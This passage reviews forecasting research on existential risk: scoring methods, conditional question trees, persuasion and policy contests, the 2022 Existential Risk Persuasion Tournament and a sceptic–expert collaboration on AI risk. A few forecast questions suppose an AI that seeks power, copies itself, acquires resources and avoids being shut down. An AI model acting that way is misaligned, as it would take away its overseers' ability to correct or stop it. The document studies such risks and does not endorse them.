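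This measure fixes two faults of the Evidence Ratio. It is calculated for each person before averaging, so a question doesn't score lower just because people start far apart. It also accounts for how likely the event is. The invented coding question scores 11.4% of the maximum when the event has a 50% chance. If the chance were 1% and the forecasts on each branch stayed the same, the score would fall to about 2.4%, while the Evidence Ratio would still be 3.

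Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions, and then spent longer on a shortlist. Eleven experts each rated a few of the shortlisted questions. For comparison, the researchers took ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, choosing mainly by number of users. The table gives average scores for some of the questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
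|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of bank accounts, voting or travel (2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down an AI that seeks power (2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| No AI is both generally capable and aligned (2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| From a site: AI wins a well-known Turing test bet (2030) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
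| From a site: AI matches human intelligence (2040) | 0.1% | 4.2% |

In the superforecasters' ratings, the tree questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the sites' questions (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

The comparison gave the tree questions an advantage, because the superforecasters' own quick ratings had helped to pick the shortlist. The sites' questions were chosen for their popularity, and popular questions are often interesting for their own sake. The researchers also shortlisted two tree questions at random from the bottom half of the first round. These scored 0.26% and 0.02%, both below the 0.28% of the sites' best question. So interviews followed by careful filtering seem to beat popularity, but the study can't show how much of the gain came from the interviews.

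Single respondents also had a large effect. One superforecaster gave the question about bank accounts and voting 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That superforecaster thought the event had only a 0.5% chance of happening, but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it did. The experts, whose average extinction estimate was 16.8% against the superforecasters' 0.25%, favoured different questions, and ranked one of the sites' questions third of the 13 they saw. McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the rankings.

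More fundamentally, the study measured how much people expected to change their minds, not whether they would or whether they would be right to. Many participants at first gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their overall estimates. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, which would at least show whether they update as they said they would.

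### Persuasion contests

An accurate forecast doesn't show the reasoning behind it, and a forecaster can be right for bad reasons. In the third use, each team therefore offers explanations meant to improve the other team's forecasts. An explanation's score is the average squared error of its readers' forecasts before they read it, minus the average afterwards. Suppose a reader moves from 30% to 50%. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, so the explanation scores 0.24. If the event doesn't happen, the score is −0.16.

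This rule penalises eloquent but misleading arguments. Karger and colleagues give the example of a team that exaggerates climate disasters to build support for a carbon tax. They expect the team's reputation to suffer because it made other people less accurate. They also want teams to lose out if they reject explanations that would have helped.

But the organiser can calculate the score only after the question resolves, and needs many questions to separate good explanations from lucky ones. If the true chance in the example is 50%, an exactly right explanation earns only 0.04 on average and loses points half the time. The average gain is much smaller for small probabilities, at 0.00008 for moving a reader from 1% to a correct 0.1%. Explanations about extinction by 2100 can't be scored at all, so the organiser can reward explanations of near-term events but has to trust that the same explanations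 hold for distant ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that when FRI ran a contest of this kind in 2022, neither side materially changed the other's views.

### Policy contests

The fourth use asks teams to predict each other's estimates of how much a policy would reduce a risk. Karger and colleagues call the reduction absolute risk mitigation:

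absolute risk mitigation = P(catastrophe without the policy) − P(catastrophe with the policy)

The formula printed in the paper has the two terms reversed, which would give helpful policies negative scores. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock use the absolute reduction in risk because halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 prevents a hundred times as much expected harm as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000.

Forecasters would assume that the government adopts the policy immediately. This is unrealistic, but it separates the policy's effect from the politics of adopting it. If forecasters had to guess when a steep carbon tax would arrive, they might rate it useless because they expect governments to act only after the sea has flooded Florida. Assuming immediate adoption also avoids the bias that arises because governments often adopt drastic policies in response to things already going badly, which makes the policies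 look harmful.

Policymakers could then compare policies by risk reduction per dollar, though this can be misleading when they have a fixed budget. Suppose a $1 million policy cuts a risk by 1%, a $100 million policy cuts it by 2%, and a $1 billion policy cuts it by 5%. The first achieves by far the largest reduction per dollar. With $100 million to spend on a single policy, Karger and colleagues would choose the second, because it achieves the largest reduction the budget allows. That is right only if the government has no better use for the other $99 million. If there are several cheap policies against other risks, reduction per dollar may be the better guide.

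Organisers would also check whether teams' values influenced their estimates. They could describe a $10 billion asteroid-monitoring programme as existing policy in one version of a question and as a new proposal in another. A team that wants to save the most lives should rate it the same both times.

Agreement between teams cannot show that their estimates are right. A question that assumes immediate adoption of a policy describes a world that will never exist, so no later event can settle it. If a government adopts the policy five years later, nobody will see what would have happened without it. In the Covid study, two teams ranked policies very similarly even though the forecasters had badly underestimated total deaths. Karger and colleagues accept that teams may share misconceptions, and hope that forecasts and explanations from earlier rounds will keep the teams grounded. Those can improve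 the estimate of risk without the policy, but they help much less in estimating what the policy would change.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) still lists conditional policy forecasts among its main activities. FRI's Josh Rosenberg wrote in a comment on the forum thread *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that fitting such forecasts to what decision-makers need remains a big challenge, and that forecasting research has had far less impact than he had hoped.

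### The estimated payoff

Karger and colleagues illustrate the plan's value with a biological threat that has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100. A policymaker who asks one trusted expert for a proposal cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, to 8%. Policy contests then make the advice 1.2 times as effective, better explanations 1.25 times, conditional trees 1.1 times and better forecasts 1.3 times:

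2 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.1 × 1.3 = 4.3 percentage points

The risk falls to 5.7%, 2.3 percentage points lower than with ordinary advice. If a billion lives are at stake, that reduction saves 23 million lives in expectation.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call these factors guesswork. The improvement from trees is 10% in the main text but 20% in a footnote. If each improvement were half as large as in the main text, the full plan would cut the risk to 7%, a reduction of 3 percentage points instead of 4.3. If trees and forecasts each made the advice 20% worse, the full plan would cut the risk by 1.9 points, slightly less than the expert's advice alone would.

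Multiplying the factors also assumes that better policies are always available. Better advice helps a government choose among its options, but cannot cut the risk by more than the best option would. If the expert has already picked a policy that cuts the risk by 2 points and the best one available would cut it by 2.5, the whole plan can cut it by at most another half a point. The estimate also leaves out the chance that the government ignores the advice.

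### How far ahead to forecast

Forecasts of the near future are more accurate, but forecasts of the distant future leave more time to act. Karger and colleagues model a forecast's usefulness as its accuracy multiplied by the value of the warning time:

accuracy = starting accuracy × d^√years

warning time = 0.5 × log₁₀(1 + years) + 0.1

The number d sets how well accuracy lasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock assume d = 0.75 for ordinary scoring and d = 0.9 for reciprocal scoring. With starting accuracy set to 1, the model gives these values.

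| Years ahead | Warning time | Usefulness, d = 0.75 | Usefulness, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

In the model, usefulness peaks at about 6 years with ordinary scoring and about 25 years with reciprocal scoring. At 25 years, forecasts are two and a half times as useful with reciprocal scoring as with ordinary scoring. All of that gain comes from the choice of d, which assumes the shadowing hypothesis, so the result is not evidence for it. McCaslin and colleagues note that most studies of human forecasting cover only the first two years. Better evidence should come from the 2022 tournament. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it included questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050 partly to let researchers study how short-run and long-run accuracy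 are related.

Critics who expect long-range accuracy to fall to chance would rather spend money on making institutions robust to any kind of shock. Karger and colleagues would keep running tournaments even if, after three years, accuracy had fallen quickly and estimates for 2030 had swung wildly. They argue for relying on a succession of five-to-ten-year forecasts, drawing on Millner and Heyen's economic model, in which short-run forecasts can replace long-run ones at acceptable cost under a wide range of conditions, provided policymakers can change course as new data arrive.

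This is a good reply for risks that give some warning and respond quickly to policy. A ban on dangerous virus research, for example, could reduce risk within months. The reply is weaker where a policy takes decades to work or a mistake is irreversible, and Karger and colleagues say the benefits of AI alignment research may come late. Their own model also only partly supports the reply. In the model, the best range for forecasts is five to ten years if reciprocal scoring does nothing to preserve accuracy, but 20 to 40 years if it works as well as they hope.

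## What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed

FRI tried out much of the plan in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar and FRI's write-up of the AI results lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it also includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the first two figures must be the wrong way round. The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

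The experts were not representative of their fields. According to figures readers quoted in the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of experts, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about existential risk is common.

### How FRI ran the tournament

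Karger explained the format in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*). Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, FRI merged the teams so the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words. Everyone forecast the main catastrophe and extinction questions, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

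For dates up to 2030, FRI scored forecasts against what happened. For later dates, it used a form of reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts, also predicted the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts, and were scored on how close those predictions came. Bonuses went to people who both predicted others accurately and wrote persuasive explanations.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed using isolated teams of proven forecasters. Participants in the XPT instead predicted the forecasts of a mixed crowd, many of whom had no forecasting record, during months of discussion. As Hadshar describes it, the reciprocal score depended on participants' predictions about other people, not on their own forecasts. If so, participants had no reason to shift their own forecasts towards the crowd's, but they also had little financial reason to work on them, except where their own view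 helped them guess everyone else's.

The four stages included no policy contests and no conditional trees. FRI left questions about engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried about information hazards, but it asked about these pathogens in a survey afterwards.

### The forecasts

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000. In rows about a single risk, the experts are specialists in that risk.

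| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups disagreed most, in percentage points, about AI. They agreed about non-human causes such as asteroids. Karger had thought that experts might be worse at handling small probabilities, and took this agreement as evidence against that. The evidence is weak, because both groups could start from the same published historical frequencies for non-human causes, and no such figures exist for AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks. Karger suggests that they may disagree with the others about how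 fragile the world is, and not only about AI.

The groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about the consequences. Superforecasters predicted that an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a list of capabilities, would exist in 2060, and experts predicted 2046. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

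In the survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour, or would transform the world as profoundly. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225%, and the experts put it at 6%, up from 2%. The comparison is rough because the survey defined extinction more loosely than the tournament had. But the experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it, so different expectations about when such AI will arrive seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement.

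When FRI asked how to spend an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, on reducing existential risk, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters' risk estimates were low.

All these numbers may depend heavily on how FRI asked for them. In FRI's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An FRI employee guessed that the wording affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could change the estimates by a factor of ten or more. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

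### Why so few people changed their minds

FRI offered money for persuading others, yet few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when events won't soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

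Both findings fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Someone who expects the danger to come from systems far more capable than those of the 2020s should give extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024, even if they reason carefully. Distance from feedback should also affect sceptics as much as worriers, because a confident forecast of 0.01% for 2100 is as hard to refute early as one of 30%.

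Participants offered more mundane reasons in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then the details had faded from memory. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether team identities had made both sides stubborn.

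A superforecaster who took part complained elsewhere that the discussion was spread too thinly over dozens of questions and should have focused on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass human level. This participant noticed no expert with substantial knowledge of machine learning, and could not get sceptical superforecasters to look closely at why recent progress in AI might be more than hype. They also thought that reciprocal scoring encouraged groupthink and might discourage people from using evidence that is hard to put into words, but that the rewards may have been too weak for this to matter much.

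Karger accepts part of this criticism. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that asking about so many subjects was a flaw and left FRI with too little data to see whether the groups converged on the short-run questions. Karger answers complaints about the quality of the debate by saying that critics can always argue people should have engaged more deeply. In a later project, people spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and still barely converged, and Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

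### Who predicted other people best

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If people who are good at predicting forecasts also tend to be good at predicting events, which is an assumption of the plan, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. The table compares the top fifth of each group, ranked by reciprocal score, with the whole group.

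| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters | All experts | Top fifth of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Hadshar thinks it plausible that reciprocal accuracy correlates with accuracy in general, which would justify giving the low estimates more weight. But she considers the evidence insufficient and leaves the judgment to readers. She also points out that superforecasters owed their higher scores to predicting other superforecasters, since superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know one another's opinions.

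A more general problem is that people often guess others' opinions by starting from their own. Anyone who does this will predict the majority well if they agree with it, whether or not the majority is right. If two participants each guess halfway between their own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI and the true median of the group they are predicting, the one whose own estimate is closer to that median will predict it more accurately.

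- A participant who believes 0.1% guesses 0.24% for superforecasters and 1.55% for experts, missing by 0.14 and 1.45 percentage points.
- A participant who believes 20% guesses 10.19% for superforecasters and 11.5% for experts, missing by 9.81 and 8.5 points.

If the penalty is squared distance, as in the 2021 version of reciprocal scoring, the worried participant's total penalty is about 80 times the other's. The two used the same method and had the same information about other people, and either could be right about AI. Because a probability cannot fall below zero, a very low estimate never produces a large error on this scale, but a high one can.

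Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the most worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts, as one would expect if they were projecting their own views onto others. This finding overlaps with the link between reciprocal scores and low estimates, because overestimating other people's forecasts by itself produces a poor reciprocal score.

Projection may not explain the whole pattern. On its own, it would favour people whose views lie between the two groups' medians, but the top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.088%, below both. In percentage points, though, 0.088% is very close to the lower median of 0.38%, and a squared-distance score would barely distinguish them. The top fifth of experts were only five people, so their medians are weak evidence. A better test would check whether, among people who hold the same view of the risk, those who predict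 others' views well also predict events well.

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the XPT report in the summer of 2024. It later used an AI model, Claude 4.5, to compare them with the published journal article. According to that comparison, FRI had not acted on several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical metrics and inference. More statistical analysis could help separate projection from skill.

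### The first questions to resolve

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, using figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

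| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

With these probabilities, superforecasters would average −2.60 on the log score, where 0 is perfect, and experts would average −1.55. The four outcomes all depend on how fast AI improved, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated outcomes would be.

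Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field.

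Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had expected superforecasters to be more accurate than experts. Across the 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the differences were not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both beat a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend.

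Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. Forecasting Research Institute staff explain that these simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions also give skilled forecasters few chances to stand out.

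Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but so far it has not. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This also weakens the case for treating high reciprocal scores as a sign of good judgment about risk. If people who predict others well were better forecasters generally, and better forecasters thought the risks were lower, then the most accurate participants should have given lower estimates too. However, the 38 questions measure skill only roughly, so FRI could have missed a weak correlation.

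Superforecasters' larger misses on AI progress are some reason to discount their low estimates of AI risk, but not a strong one, because superforecasters still put extinction by 2100 at only 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

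### Bringing the two sides together

The 2022 paper's advice was that opponents should settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues applied this to AI risk. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts. Participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and on video calls, and looking for cruxes, meaning near-term questions whose answers would change their estimates.

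Participants forecast the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, which included extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Events outside the debate also contributed to these small changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

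Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed simply because they had failed to engage. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Sceptics thought such a finding had only about a 1% chance of happening, but it would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

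A small expected effect is partly unavoidable, because anyone who expects new evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now. A question can therefore be expected to bring two people's estimates closer together only if at least one of them misjudges how likely its possible answers are.

The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with sceptics giving this a 90% chance and concerned participants 88%. Sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and concerned participants 40%. These outcomes included the loss of half the population and very low human well-being as well as extinction, which partly explains the agreement. The two sides still disagreed sharply about timing. The median concerned participant expected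 AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to broader worldviews. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave those arguments more weight, and started from the observation that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals extinct. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information.
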